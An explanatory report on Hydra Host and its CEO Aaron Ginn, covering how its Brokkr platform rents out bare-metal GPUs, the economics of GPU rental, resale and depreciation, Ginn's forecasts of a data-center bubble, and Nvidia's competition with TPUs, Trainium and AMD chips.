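# Aaron Ginn and Hydra Host on GPU clouds and the market for AI compute

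## Hydra Host and how it rents out other companies' GPUs

Aaron Ginn is the co-founder and chief executive of Hydra Host, an American company that helps independent data centers rent out GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. He also co-founded the Foundation for American Innovation, which brings together the technology industry and policymakers. His Hydra Host biography, *Aaron Ginn*, also lists leadership roles at the clothing retailer Everlane and the web-discovery service StumbleUpon, and a digital marketing agency he helped found, Fabius Labs. Ginn comments often on GPU prices, on Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, and on who should be able to buy them. He has a stake in all three because his company earns money when data centers buy and rent out Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia is one of its investors.

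### How GPU rental works

*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $256,000 to $270,000 in late 2024. Many AI companies rent compute, meaning processing capacity for AI work, instead of buying servers. Sellers usually price it per GPU per hour.

Some customers rent GPUs from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others use a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs; CoreWeave is the largest. Hyperscalers can raise money more cheaply than neoclouds, but Patel and Nishball found that they charge much more, partly because their customers already keep data and other software with them. Even Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month with neoclouds at the time.

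Cloud companies often use software called a hypervisor to split a physical server into several virtual machines. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical server. Virtual machines are easier to deploy, but the hypervisor limits how far a customer can configure them, according to DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs vs GPU Droplets*. Hydra Host deals mainly in bare metal. It uses its own software, Brokkr, to set up, monitor, bill for and rent out servers. The company now also markets Brokkr as Hydra OS.

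### One server's path through Brokkr

The process begins with a data center operator or an investor who has space and power but no GPUs. According to its *Build the Future of AI With Us*, Hydra Host helps plan the racks and cooling and orders the hardware through its relationships with Nvidia and the server makers. A typical purchase is the Lenovo ThinkSystem SR680a V3, a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs that appears in Lenovo's *Hydra Host revolutionizes how cloud data centers deliver GPU compute*. For buyers who need to borrow, Hydra Host advertises equipment financing from $15 million to more than $250 million. The lenders judge the loan partly on usage data that Hydra Host can provide from Brokkr. Hydra Host can also look for the renters whose payments will cover the loan.

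Installation starts once the data center has signed a contract. According to Hydra Host's *Installation Overview*, Hydra Host and the data center first check the building's network and equipment together. Hydra Host then ships a kit called the Brokkr Bridge, which contains two small servers and their mounts. The data center's staff connect the kit to the GPU servers' network, and Hydra Host's engineers test the connection.

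From then on most of the work is automatic. The Bridge finds each server, configures its network settings and installs an operating system over the network. It also gives Hydra Host remote control of the hardware. According to Hydra Host's *Introduction to Brokkr*, the instructions come from a control plane, a central program that runs on the company's own infrastructure. The program also tracks which servers are free.

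The data center sets the price and decides which servers to put on the Brokkr marketplace. It can also keep a machine for its own use, as Hydra Host's *DCIM (Data Center Inventory Management)* explains. Hydra Host's *Brokkr. Monetization Platform for Bare Metal GPU Infrastructure* lists other outlets: long contracts with Hydra Host's partners, sales through other companies' marketplaces, rentals to the data center's own customers, and Hydra Interruptible, a cheaper service for idle servers.

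A customer with a payment method on file claims a listed server on the website or through an API, which lets the customer's own software place the order. Brokkr then prepares the machine and adds it to the customer's account, a step Hydra Host's *Inventory* calls provisioning. The customer can choose the operating system and disk layout and gets full administrative control. Brokkr meters usage, invoices the customer and processes the payment. If hardware fails, Hydra Host's engineers diagnose the fault and work with the technicians on site.

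The customer terminates the server at the end of the rental. Brokkr also has a reset command that wipes a machine and reinstalls its operating system. Hydra Host's *Deployments* says the current customer can order this reset, but does not say whether it also runs automatically before the next customer arrives.

### Who owns the servers and who bears the risk

Hydra Host's partners own most or all of this hardware. "Operators keep their ownership. They keep their margin," the company promises in Hydra Host's *We're Building the Infrastructure Layer of the AI Economy*. In a newer arrangement, the "AI Factory Franchise", a financial institution owns the servers and Hydra Host runs them from end to end. ("AI factory" is Nvidia's and Hydra Host's name for a data center built for AI work.)

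The owner therefore bears the cost of an empty hour first, having paid for the server and possibly still owing money on it. A long contract moves that risk to the customer for its duration. Hydra Host tells prospective partners that its network "ensures utilization and return on investment from day one", but its public descriptions of the service include no promise of a minimum payment. Hydra Host also does not say there whether it ever commits to paying for capacity before finding a renter. If it does make such commitments, it carries some of the risk too.

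Hydra Host earns money by selling software to data centers, running the marketplace, brokering compute and procuring hardware. It also offers consulting and has a partner program with revenue sharing. It publishes no commission rate or breakdown of revenue. In a funding announcement, Hydra Host (2025) said that the total value of the transactions it handled grew 331-fold in 2024, while its revenue grew 18-fold. If both figures are right, the company kept about one-eighteenth as much of each transaction dollar as it had a year before. Taking on large hardware orders at thin margins could explain the drop, but Hydra Host has not given a reason.

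Patel and Nishball divide the market into hyperscalers, neocloud giants, emerging neoclouds, and a fourth group of "Brokers, Platforms and Aggregators". Companies in the fourth group own no GPUs and generally avoid exposure to rental prices. A platform, in their terms, helps owners set up and market their machines, much as Shopify does for shopkeepers. An aggregator runs a marketplace like Amazon's. Hydra Host does both. Patel and Nishball warn that customers of any company in this group may not be able to see how much of the price goes to the middleman.

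Hydra Host has competitors in this role, including its investor Nvidia. Buyers can use Nvidia's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads* to browse capacity and send a request, which Nvidia's cloud partners accept or reject. Hydra Host is itself an Nvidia cloud partner.

Scattered capacity suits inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, better than it suits training large models. Training a large model ties many servers together, so one failure can stop them all. Inference often needs only one server at a time, and software can send a failed request elsewhere. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) compare a top-rated provider with a middling one at the same price per GPU hour. On large training jobs, the better provider was 5 to 15% cheaper once they counted downtime and engineers' time. For single-server inference the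 gap was under 1%, even though they assumed that the middling provider took eight hours to replace a failed server and the better one took 15 minutes. They think this is why inference companies can make good use of spare capacity from lesser-known providers around the world.

Hydra Host's known customers fit that account. Parasail, an inference company, rents GPUs through Hydra Host and bought its first fleet of Nvidia B300s with Hydra Host's help. Modular, which sells an inference platform, lists Hydra Host in its *Trust Center* as a supplier of GPU resources.

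### Confidential Metal

A customer who rents through Brokkr puts its data on a machine in someone else's building, under software that a third company controls. Hydra Host's standard contract, its *Terms of Service*, also allows it to "inspect or collect data stored through our Services" for purposes that include security, performance and law enforcement.

Hydra Host offers Confidential Metal to customers who cannot accept this. Ordinary disk encryption protects data only while it is in storage. Confidential Metal keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine works on it, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of the main processor, and a matching feature of Nvidia's GPUs. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer can run a remote attestation, a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. According to Hydra Host,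 neither it nor the operator of the building can then see the data in the protected memory.

The company advertises the product with the words "no hypervisor", which needs some qualification because its design includes a confidential virtual machine based on Ubuntu. The customer still has the physical server to itself, but the protected work runs inside the virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security analysis, explains that Nvidia's GPU protection depends on a processor feature such as TDX, which protects a virtual machine from the system that hosts it.

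As of June 30, 2026, Hydra Host still labeled its one-click TDX setup a beta release and told users to expect "some rough edges". The security analysis tested Nvidia's technology, not Hydra Host's installation of it. For now, the only evidence that Hydra Host is locked out is the company's own description and whatever each customer verifies through attestation.

### Growth and funding

Hydra Host started in 2021 with crypto miners as its first customers, according to the technology news site Refresh Miami. The independent data centers it worked with often had spare capacity but no software or sales staff to rent it out. Hydra Host launched Brokkr on October 29, 2023. The name refers to both a blacksmith in Norse mythology and the business of brokering. In the launch post, *Introducing Brokkr* (2023), the company argued that compute is a commodity and that hyperscalers obscure this by making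 it hard for customers to leave. At that stage, its staff still had to sign up every user by hand.

Hydra Host raised its early money in small rounds. Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, led a seed round of $8 million, according to TBPN Digest's *HydraHost raises $8M at a $500M SAFE cap* (2025), a machine-written digest of the technology talk show TBPN. By February 2025, Flume Ventures, the firm of Sun Microsystems co-founder Scott McNealy, had led another round of $8 million, which brought the total to $22 million. Investors in that round bought the right to receive shares later, at a price based on a company value capped at $500 million. The cap does not show what the company was worth. Two of the investors, the chief executives of the GPU cloud companies Crusoe and Sesterce, were also customers.

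It is unclear how many GPUs the company managed at that point. On February 10, 2025, Hydra Host announced that it had 3,706 servers and 29,648 GPUs "under management". A day later, TBPN Digest reported 15,000 GPUs in 30 data centers. The larger number is exactly eight times the number of servers, which suggests that someone multiplied instead of counting, since Brokkr has also listed servers with four, five, seven and sixteen GPUs. Multiplying alone would not explain a gap of nearly half, and the two figures may cover different things. According to the digest, Ginn aimed to manage a million GPUs within two years, or by about February 2027.

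In Lenovo's case study, the company's head of business development, Nick Sedar, cited more than 20,000 GPUs in 40 data centers by mid-2025. That averages about 500 GPUs, or some 60 servers, per site. By comparison, the largest neoclouds in late 2024 already had or were planning well over 100,000 H100s or their equivalent. In the summer of 2025, Hydra Host joined DGX Cloud Lepton, Nvidia's own marketplace for compute, and announced a deployment of B300 chips in El Salvador.

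Hydra Host (2026) announced its largest round on June 15, 2026, raising $100 million from investors led by Kindred Ventures. Nvidia, ARK Invest, Comcast Ventures, Magnetar and Founders Fund also took part. Refresh Miami, a local outlet, reported a valuation "approaching $800 million", which is plausible given the earlier $500 million ceiling. Neither Hydra Host's announcement nor the trade publication SiliconANGLE's *GPU infrastructure management startup Hydra Host raises $100M* (2026) gave a valuation, so the figure rests on Refresh Miami's report alone.

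The June announcement put Brokkr in more than 50 data centers but did not give the number of GPUs. In the latest count, on a web page from July 2026, Hydra Host still claimed "20,000+ GPUs" in "40+ data centers", the same numbers as a year earlier. Its home page, *The Foundation of AI Infrastructure*, still listed 40+ data centers in November 2026. These pages may be out of date, but unless the true number of GPUs is far higher, the company has reached about 2% of Ginn's target with two months to go. Elsewhere Hydra Host advertises servers "across 93+ data center locations", without explaining how that fits with the 40 to 50 data centers it says it works with.

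Hydra Host's claims about its customers are also hard to check. It says most major inference platforms rely on it, along with many GPU marketplaces and frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI models), but it names few of them. Verizon Business praised the company in the same announcement, though its praise was based on a trial.

### The ClusterMAX review

The most detailed outside test of the service is unfavorable. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, the second edition of its GPU cloud reviews, SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers and surveyed more than 140 customers (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). It rated Hydra Host "Underperforming", below the top four tiers, which run from Platinum to Bronze. Bronze is the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis directly recommends.

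The first complaint Nanos, Nishball and Patel make in *Hydra Host* is that the company had no security attestation and had lost some business with Fortune 500 companies as a result. It was waiting for a SOC 2 Type II report. The hosting company Sevalla explains that an independent auditor preparing this kind of report judges a company's controls over a period of time, rather than on a single date as in a Type I report.

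Eight GPU models were "at capacity" during the test, including the A100, an older data-center chip, and the much newer B200. The reviewers could rent eight-GPU servers with H100s in Vietnam and with H200s in India, Japan or Washington, as well as several machines with older or less powerful chips. Renting out every server benefits the owners but leaves customers with less choice. The "at capacity" label doesn't show whether Hydra Host had rented out eight B200s or a thousand.

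Nanos and colleagues also found it hard to tell which provider they would be renting from. This matters because, under the terms of service, a customer who rents a server accepts any rules its supplier has set for its use. The same terms cap Hydra Host's total liability at $100. Customers also had to pay for a week in advance, with a promised refund for unused time, and the reviewers did not consider this a true on-demand service.

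The test covered only servers that anyone could order through Brokkr, not the larger clusters that Hydra Host sets up for individual customers. The reviewers hoped to test those clusters for their next update. They thought the company could rise to Bronze or Silver quickly if it fixed critical problems such as the missing attestation and the shortage of modern GPUs.

That update, ClusterMAX 2.1, came out in April 2026 without a new test of Hydra Host. Nanos and colleagues added a small set of providers and put off a full round of tests until version 3.0. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* still listed 2.0 as the current published rating, so Hydra Host was still rated "Underperforming".

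It is unclear whether Hydra Host now has its SOC 2 Type II attestation. The company lists "SOC2 compliance" among Brokkr's features, and since at least March 2026 it has referred customers to Vanta, a compliance software provider, for its security documents. Neither confirms that an auditor has issued a Type II report, so a prospective customer would have to ask for the report.

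## GPU prices, idle hours and the risk of overbuilding

The return on a GPU server depends on its hourly price and its utilization, the share of available hours that customers rent. Ginn describes Hydra Host as a way for businesses to "monetize unused GPUs", which its early data center partners had trouble selling. In August 2025, he spoke on the investing podcast Pitch The PM about utilization, resale, payback periods and an emerging spot market, in which customers rent for short periods at the going rate.

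The commercial argument starts with the servers' idle time, since they earn nothing between one long rental and the next. If many buyers could rent them at short notice, the servers would sit idle for fewer hours. If used servers were also easy to sell, the owner could recover part of the purchase price, and a lender could sell them after a default. Both require a liquid market, one with enough buyers and sellers that an owner can rent out or sell servers quickly without a deep price cut.

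It is hard to tell how much capacity sits idle because Hydra Host publishes no utilization rate. It advertises idle servers across its network, yet SemiAnalysis found eight GPU models at capacity on Brokkr in 2025. Both can be true, since a server between long contracts may not be on open sale. But the fewer hours servers sit idle, the less their owners can gain from a better market for those hours.

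### Hydra Interruptible

Hydra Host rents out servers during these gaps through Hydra Interruptible. According to Hydra Host's *Unlock Unbeatable Price*, customers rent whole servers with no minimum term at 20 to 50% below the on-demand price (the rate for renting without a long commitment). When a reserved customer needs the machine, the current renter gets two minutes' notice.

Setting up a server takes 5 to 20 minutes, so a renter who waits for the warning before ordering a replacement will be without one for at least three minutes. Inference platforms can tolerate that gap, and a batch job that saves its progress can resume later. Hydra Host also suggests the service for distributed training, where losing a server does more damage. The service is in private beta, and the company has not published how many hours it sells through it.

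Suppose a data center charges $2.50 per GPU hour and has 70% of its hours under contract, so its revenue averages $1.75 per available hour. Renting another 15% of its hours at a 40% discount, or $1.50 each, would add $0.225 per available hour and raise its revenue by 13%.

Customers who now pay full price may switch to the discounted price, and the owner loses $1 for each hour they switch. The owner loses the whole gain if customers switch 22.5% of all hours, which is nearly a third of the hours under contract.

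The result depends heavily on the size of the discount. An owner that sells an extra share *h* of its hours at a discount *d* breaks even when customers move *h*(1 − *d*)/*d* of all hours from full price to the discounted price. With the same extra 15%, a 20% discount leaves the owner ahead until 60% of all hours have moved, while a 50% discount leaves it ahead only until 15% have moved.

The example leaves out electricity and Hydra Host's fee, both of which would shrink the gain. It also assumes that contract customers pay the on-demand price, but they often sign long contracts to pay less, so the owner would lose less when one switched. The two-minute notice also limits switching, because a customer who needs a server to stay up can't use the cheaper service.

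### Are GPU hours interchangeable?

Hydra Host argued in 2023 that compute is a commodity. Brannin McBee, co-founder of the neocloud CoreWeave, disagrees. "GPU compute today is not fungible," he said in Odd Lots' *How CoreWeave Sees the Market for Compute Right Now* (2026), meaning that an hour from one supplier is not interchangeable with an hour from another. He argued that the same H100 performs differently in different clouds, partly because operators configure the hardware differently but mostly because they run it differently. A good operator can predict that a GPU is about to fail and replace it before the customer loses time. One measure of the difference is model FLOPs utilization, which compares the computing a job gets done with the hardware's theoretical maximum.

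McBee traded natural gas, electricity and agricultural products for more than a decade, and he thinks compute may become a commodity in the long run. He doesn't expect it soon because the machines are getting harder to operate. Servers from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, typically hold eight GPUs and are mostly air-cooled. CoreWeave's systems from the newer Blackwell generation put 72 GPUs in a rack and are overwhelmingly liquid-cooled.

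CoreWeave sells its skill as an operator, so McBee has a reason to stress these differences, but SemiAnalysis' cost comparison supports him on large training jobs. In the same comparison, the choice of provider made almost no difference to the cost of single-server inference, the part of the market where Ginn's idea looks most workable. McBee told Odd Lots that customers can find one GPU or tens of GPUs far more easily than a large cluster.

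Customers may also have become more willing to switch suppliers. "GPUs made everyone multi cloud," Ginn said on TBPN in December 2025. Before that, he argued, companies that used several clouds had usually ended up with them through acquisitions. A customer that already runs its software on several clouds can more easily rent a cheap server from an unfamiliar provider.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices. A data center that feared falling rents could sell futures and collect a payment if prices dropped. The contracts would follow indexes from the data company Silicon Data. The company gathers prices from cloud providers, data centers and private rentals and converts them into a standard hourly rate, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.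 Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, later reported that CME would not have approval from its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, by early October.

Even with approval, the futures would work differently from oil futures. A trader who expects oil to cost more next month can buy some now and store it, which ties today's price to the futures price. A GPU hour cannot be stored and, as 杨 points out, its value is gone once the hour passes, so the usual pricing rules for commodity futures do not apply.

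An index also hides large differences between sellers. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% higher. A data center whose own price fell while the index held steady would get nothing from its futures. Futures also would not compensate it for a server that nobody rented.

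Long contracts also limit the market by taking GPU hours out of it. McBee said that AI labs had signed three-year contracts with CoreWeave a year or two earlier and now wanted five years. These are take-or-pay contracts, so the customer pays even for hours it does not use. Two months later, though, The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long* reported that CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius were moving toward shorter deals, which make sense for a seller who expects rents to rise.

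### What old GPUs are worth

The case for resale depends on how quickly a GPU loses its value. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and a longer expected life makes their yearly profits look higher. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the large technology companies have stretched this period too far. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

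Nvidia answers that older chips find new buyers, who use them for inference and other computing. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy rejected that argument in *AI Chip Lifespans*. He noted that Nvidia's data center revenue exceeded $115 billion a year and that the market for older chips was a fraction of that size. He expected each new generation of chips to lower the price of the previous one.

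In his account, electricity makes the problem worse. A data center with a fixed supply of power can earn more by replacing an old chip with one that does more work per watt. Anyone who buys the old chip also needs power and cooling, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies that want to sell.

Kshirsagar's main evidence was GPU rental prices. The price of an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.50, and Silicon Data put it at $2.10 on December 17, 2025. The older A100 rented for $1.35. He thought these prices were little more than the cost of running the machines, and he predicted that H100s in power-constrained data centers would become uneconomical "at any rental price" once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

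Rents have gone up since then. The $2.74 transaction price from October 2026 is 30% above Silicon Data's December figure, although the two may not measure exactly the same thing. H100 and H200 prices rose again in the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 reached $9.52 an hour and the B300 was at $10.85. EconoTimes calls these implied prices, so customers may have paid something different.

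McBee says the demand exists because companies do not need the newest model for every question and can send simple requests to smaller models, which run well on older chips. He thinks H100s could last six, seven or eight years, and A100s longer. CoreWeave owns many older GPUs and benefits if lenders believe this. The research firm Alpine Macro had made a similar case in December 2025. According to Ma, its analysts noted that better software can make the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, and that Google was still fully using its own seven- and eight-year-old chips.

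The rise in rents is strong evidence against Kshirsagar's prediction so far. Rents rose while data centers with available power were scarce, which is when he expected owners to throw out their H100s. But most H100s have not yet reached the five or six years over which companies write them off, and a shortage can keep almost any working chip in use. Rents are also an imperfect guide to resale prices, because a buyer of used servers still has to find somewhere to run them. Ginn's resale market looks plausible in the conditions of 2026, but an owner would need it most in a glut, when many others would be selling too.

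In August 2025, Ginn treated falling compute costs as a law of nature that every AI company could rely on, but hourly H100 rents have since risen. He was thinking mainly of the cost per token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. That cost can fall even as rents rise if newer chips and software produce more tokens per hour.

### Margins in bare-metal rental

GPU owners can charge high rents and still earn low profits. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* estimates the income from one B200 in the United States, averaged over five years. Out of every $100 in revenue, about $65 remains after direct costs such as power, $62 after overhead, and $8 after depreciation. The estimate assumes that the owner borrowed nothing, so interest on any loan would reduce the $8 further.

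An 8% price drop would wipe out the profit if costs stayed the same. McKinsey says returns also flatline if utilization falls below 80%. It puts the typical margin before depreciation at 55 to 65%, which leaves many owners with even thinner margins than the one in the example.

McKinsey expects hourly GPU prices to fall steadily as new chips come out. The A100's list price fell from $3.10 an hour in 2021 to $1.50 in 2025, and McKinsey projected that the B200's would fall from $4.40 to $2.20 by its fifth year. Owners therefore have four or five years to recover their money, while also buying newer chips to stay competitive.

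These numbers cast doubt on Kshirsagar's claim that H100 rents had sunk close to running costs. McKinsey's projected B200 prices average $3.32 an hour, so a B200's costs before depreciation come to roughly $1.26 per rented hour. An H100 uses less power, so at $2.10 an hour its owner was probably covering the running costs comfortably, though perhaps not the purchase price.

Large contracts give a neocloud steady utilization and make it more credible to investors, but McKinsey cites reports of gross margins of only 14 to 16% after labor, power and depreciation. Some neoclouds get more than half their revenue from one or two customers. McKinsey doubts that most neoclouds can survive on rentals alone, because there are more than 100 of them worldwide and little distinguishes one bare-metal server from another. It suggests that they add software and managed services, serve governments that want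 independence from hyperscalers, or grow along with AI startups. But selling more software puts neoclouds in competition with the hyperscalers that are often their largest customers.

Ginn's approach is to get more revenue from the same servers, which is attractive because margins are thin. An owner who started with McKinsey's $8 of profit, added 13% to revenue and kept two-thirds of the addition after costs would double that profit. With margins this thin, however, the owner could also lose the whole $8 if too many full-price customers moved to the discount. Rental prices in 2026 have probably given existing owners wider margins than McKinsey expected, because it projected that B200 prices would fall from the second year.

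### Ginn's forecasts of a bubble

In an August 2025 interview, Ginn said he expected many data center projects to fail. He thought that GPUs were not overbuilt but that data centers would be. He said lenders kept tight control over loans for GPUs, which age quickly, but almost none over loans for data centers, which they saw as assets that would last 15 or 20 years. He called data center lending "very aggressive". He thought some buildings would stand empty because they could not supply enough power in the space available for the new chips.

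In December 2025, the hosts of TBPN asked Ginn about data centers in space, and he answered with a forecast about announced projects in general: "Most of the stuff that has been announced will not happen." He estimated that companies would build about 50% of what had been announced, then gave the example of five announced gigawatts becoming two, which is 40%. He blamed slow approvals, limited power and a lack of political will in the United States. He added that many announcements were really attempts to raise money.

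This time he described lenders as "quite conservative". He said they wanted contracts with customers who were sure to pay and had little confidence in offtake (commitments to buy capacity) from customers other than the hyperscalers. He thought the market was nowhere near a bubble. As an example of reckless lending, he joked about a local credit union making loans for B300 GPUs.

In both August and December, Ginn said lending for GPUs was tight. He could also be right that companies announce far more than they build and that some of what they do build is unsuitable. But his accounts of lending for data centers conflict. In December he was discussing whole projects, whose backers put up 10 to 15% of the money and have to raise the rest. If lenders were cautious about those projects, that would contradict his August claim that they were lending with almost no control. Lenders may have become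 stricter in those four months, or Ginn may have switched from buildings to GPUs as he spoke. He did not explain the change.

By June 2026, there was little sign of a general surplus of data centers. McBee told Odd Lots that CoreWeave's main bottleneck was the powered shell, a building with electricity and cooling ready for servers. Transformers, backup batteries and qualified electricians were delaying construction. This counts against Ginn's August forecast, although unsuitable buildings could still sit empty while suitable ones are scarce. A site designed for air-cooled servers may be of little use for racks that need liquid cooling.

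The December forecast has held up better. McBee also described an "enormous gap" between signing a power deal and delivering billable GPU hours. He gave no completion rate, so his account supports Ginn's general point but not the figure of one half.

CoreWeave's borrowing fits what Ginn said about lenders in December. The company had raised more than $21 billion in 2026 by the time of the interview. One of its recent loans had an investment-grade rating and an interest rate 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. CoreWeave puts the GPUs and the customer contracts into a separate company, and the customers' payments cover the debt. The lenders are relying on five years of promised income as well as the chips.

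Financing is a problem for Ginn's idea of a market with more short rentals. A data center that sells GPU hours on two minutes' notice may leave fewer of them idle, but it has no promised income to show a lender. Independent data centers would still need long contracts to borrow on good terms, and would sell their remaining hours as short rentals.

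## Nvidia's dominance and the chips that compete with it

In his remarks about AI chips, Ginn in effect argues for filling an independent data center with Nvidia GPUs. The alternatives include GPUs from Nvidia's main rival AMD and custom chips that hyperscalers design themselves. The best-known custom chips are Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium.

Ginn argues that moving work off Nvidia's GPUs is expensive. He thinks custom chips attract few buyers because cloud companies build them to depend less on Nvidia, and would not want to rely on a competitor's chips instead. So a data center looking for renters is safer with the chips most renters already use.

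On TBPN in December 2025, Ginn called it "absolutely absurd and insane" to say that switching to TPUs costs little. He was "pretty bearish" on Trainium and doubted that TPUs would spread beyond Google, though he thought they suited Google's habit of making things for itself. He thought Meta was the most likely outside buyer and Apple a possible one. He was more optimistic about AMD, which he considered the most credible rival to Nvidia in general-purpose AI computing, and he thought its software was improving.

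In a June 2026 interview, Ginn guessed that "probably five customers" would ever buy the hyperscalers' custom chips. He compared Nvidia's GPUs to a Porsche Cayenne Turbo, which is expensive but fast and roomy, and the custom chips to a motorcycle or a Skoda. He argued that as long as power and data center space are scarce, buyers will keep choosing the chip that can do everything.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

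Much of the switching cost comes from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes a compiler, which turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Programs written in CUDA run on Nvidia's hardware.

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA routines for them and can also work with other chips, so a standard model may need few changes to run on them. Kernels, the small programs that engineers write to make particular operations run fast, are harder to move. Engineers have to translate or rewrite them for AMD's platform, ROCm, or for Google's TPU software. Then they have to check that the model still gives the right answers, tune its speed and learn how the new machines fail.

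A large company can spread this cost over far more chips. Suppose a move costs $10 million in engineers' time and cuts the compute bill by 20%. It pays for itself once the company has moved work that would have cost $50 million on the old chips. A move that costs *F* and saves a share *s* of the bill breaks even at *F*/*s*. A startup that spends $5 million a year on compute would need ten years to break even, while an AI lab that spends $5 billion a year would need six months, even if its move cost 50 times as much.

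Ginn accepted that very large spending could justify a switch, but he compared this to the old argument for using several clouds, which he said persuaded almost nobody until GPUs came along. The comparison partly weakens his case, since it suggests that companies will accept the trouble of a second supplier once compute matters enough to them.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks people give CUDA too much credit for Nvidia's position. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that the biggest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip to fit each other. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model contains many smaller networks called experts and uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs.

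Patel says OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, meaning that they use a smaller part of the network for each token, and that this gives the two companies reason to choose different hardware. If he is right, translating the code is not enough to switch chips, because the model itself may suit one chip better than another. That supports Ginn's claim about switching costs, but such costs can also help Nvidia's rivals, since a lab that designs its next model around TPUs may find it expensive to go back to Nvidia.

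### A few very large buyers

TPUs already had a major outside customer when Ginn spoke in December 2025. Anthropic had agreed that October to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU capacity. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, which they called the two best models in the world at the time, relied on TPUs and Trainium for most of their training and inference. They added that Google was now selling physical TPUs to several companies.

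Ginn's doubt that TPUs would spread beyond Google was therefore out of date if he meant their use by other companies. He may have meant their installation in other companies' data centers, but that doubt was soon out of date too. In spring 2026, Google said it would sell TPUs directly to customers for their own data centers, according to The Information.

He was right about Meta. Google was pitching TPUs to Meta and financial institutions two weeks before his interview, according to The Information's *Google Battles Nvidia with TPUs and OpenAI With Pretraining, Automating Wall Street* (2025). In May 2026, Nick Robbins, a vice president at CoreWeave, named Google, Anthropic and Meta as the top TPU users.

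The Information's *AMD Revenue Jumps 38%, Anthropic’s $200B Google Deal* (2026) covered a $200 billion deal between Anthropic and Google. The investment firm Blackstone is putting $5 billion into a new company that will offer computing on TPUs and plans to have its first 500 megawatts running by 2027, according to Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links for May 23, 2026* (2026).

Outside demand for Amazon's Trainium chips is also concentrated. SemiAnalysis (2025) described Trainium2 as aimed at Anthropic and at Amazon's Bedrock service, through which customers pay to use AI models. Amazon and Anthropic have since planned a Trainium expansion of several gigawatts. Companies that use a model through Bedrock may be running on Trainium without having chosen a chip, so they would not appear in a count of chip buyers.

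OpenAI has also looked beyond Nvidia. It signed a deal worth more than $20 billion with Cerebras, which makes an unusually large chip for inference, according to *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip*. According to the episode's summary, OpenAI doesn't depend on CUDA for inference, though it still trains on GPUs. The Information reported that OpenAI has also developed its own chip with Broadcom.

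AMD, the rival Ginn rated highest, has won some of the same customers. TBPN (2026) covered a $5 billion partnership between AMD and Anthropic in July. AMD's 38% rise in revenue, reported in May, is weaker evidence because the company also sells ordinary processors, and AI agents were increasing demand for those.

Ginn's guess of five customers for the hyperscalers' chips could be about right, but those customers can fill many data centers. The average site in Hydra Host's network had about 60 servers in 2025. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, Anthropic's gigawatt of TPUs would use as much power as more than 1,600 of those sites.

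Nvidia has kept growing despite all this. In August 2026, analysts polled by Bloomberg estimated that its quarterly revenue had nearly doubled in a year to $92 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* (2026). At that rate, it would take in $200 billion, the value of Anthropic's whole deal with Google, in about six and a half months. All chipmakers can increase their revenue when chips are scarce, so market share is a better measure of whether Nvidia is gaining on its rivals. The Information's *Inside DeepSeek’s $7.4B Funding, Broadcom’s $35B Backstop, Nvidia’s Inference Rise* (2026) reported that Nvidia's share of the AI inference market had risen to 74% over the past year. This is good evidence for Ginn, because inference is where customers should find it easiest to switch away from Nvidia.

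### What an independent data center should install

Neocloud executives agree with Ginn that their customers want Nvidia GPUs. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, told The Information that 99% of the demand his company sees is for them. He said the few people who ask about TPUs have often worked at Google. Lambda and CoreWeave were not planning to adopt TPUs soon either, and Google's earlier talks with CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting them had largely failed.

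Nebius sees 99% of demand going to Nvidia, while Nvidia has 74% of the inference market. One likely reason for the gap is that the largest users of other chips deal directly with Google or Amazon. Customers who want TPUs also have little reason to call a company that doesn't offer them. Boroditsky's 99% figure is therefore a fairly good guide to the customers an independent data center might win, but a poor guide to the whole market.

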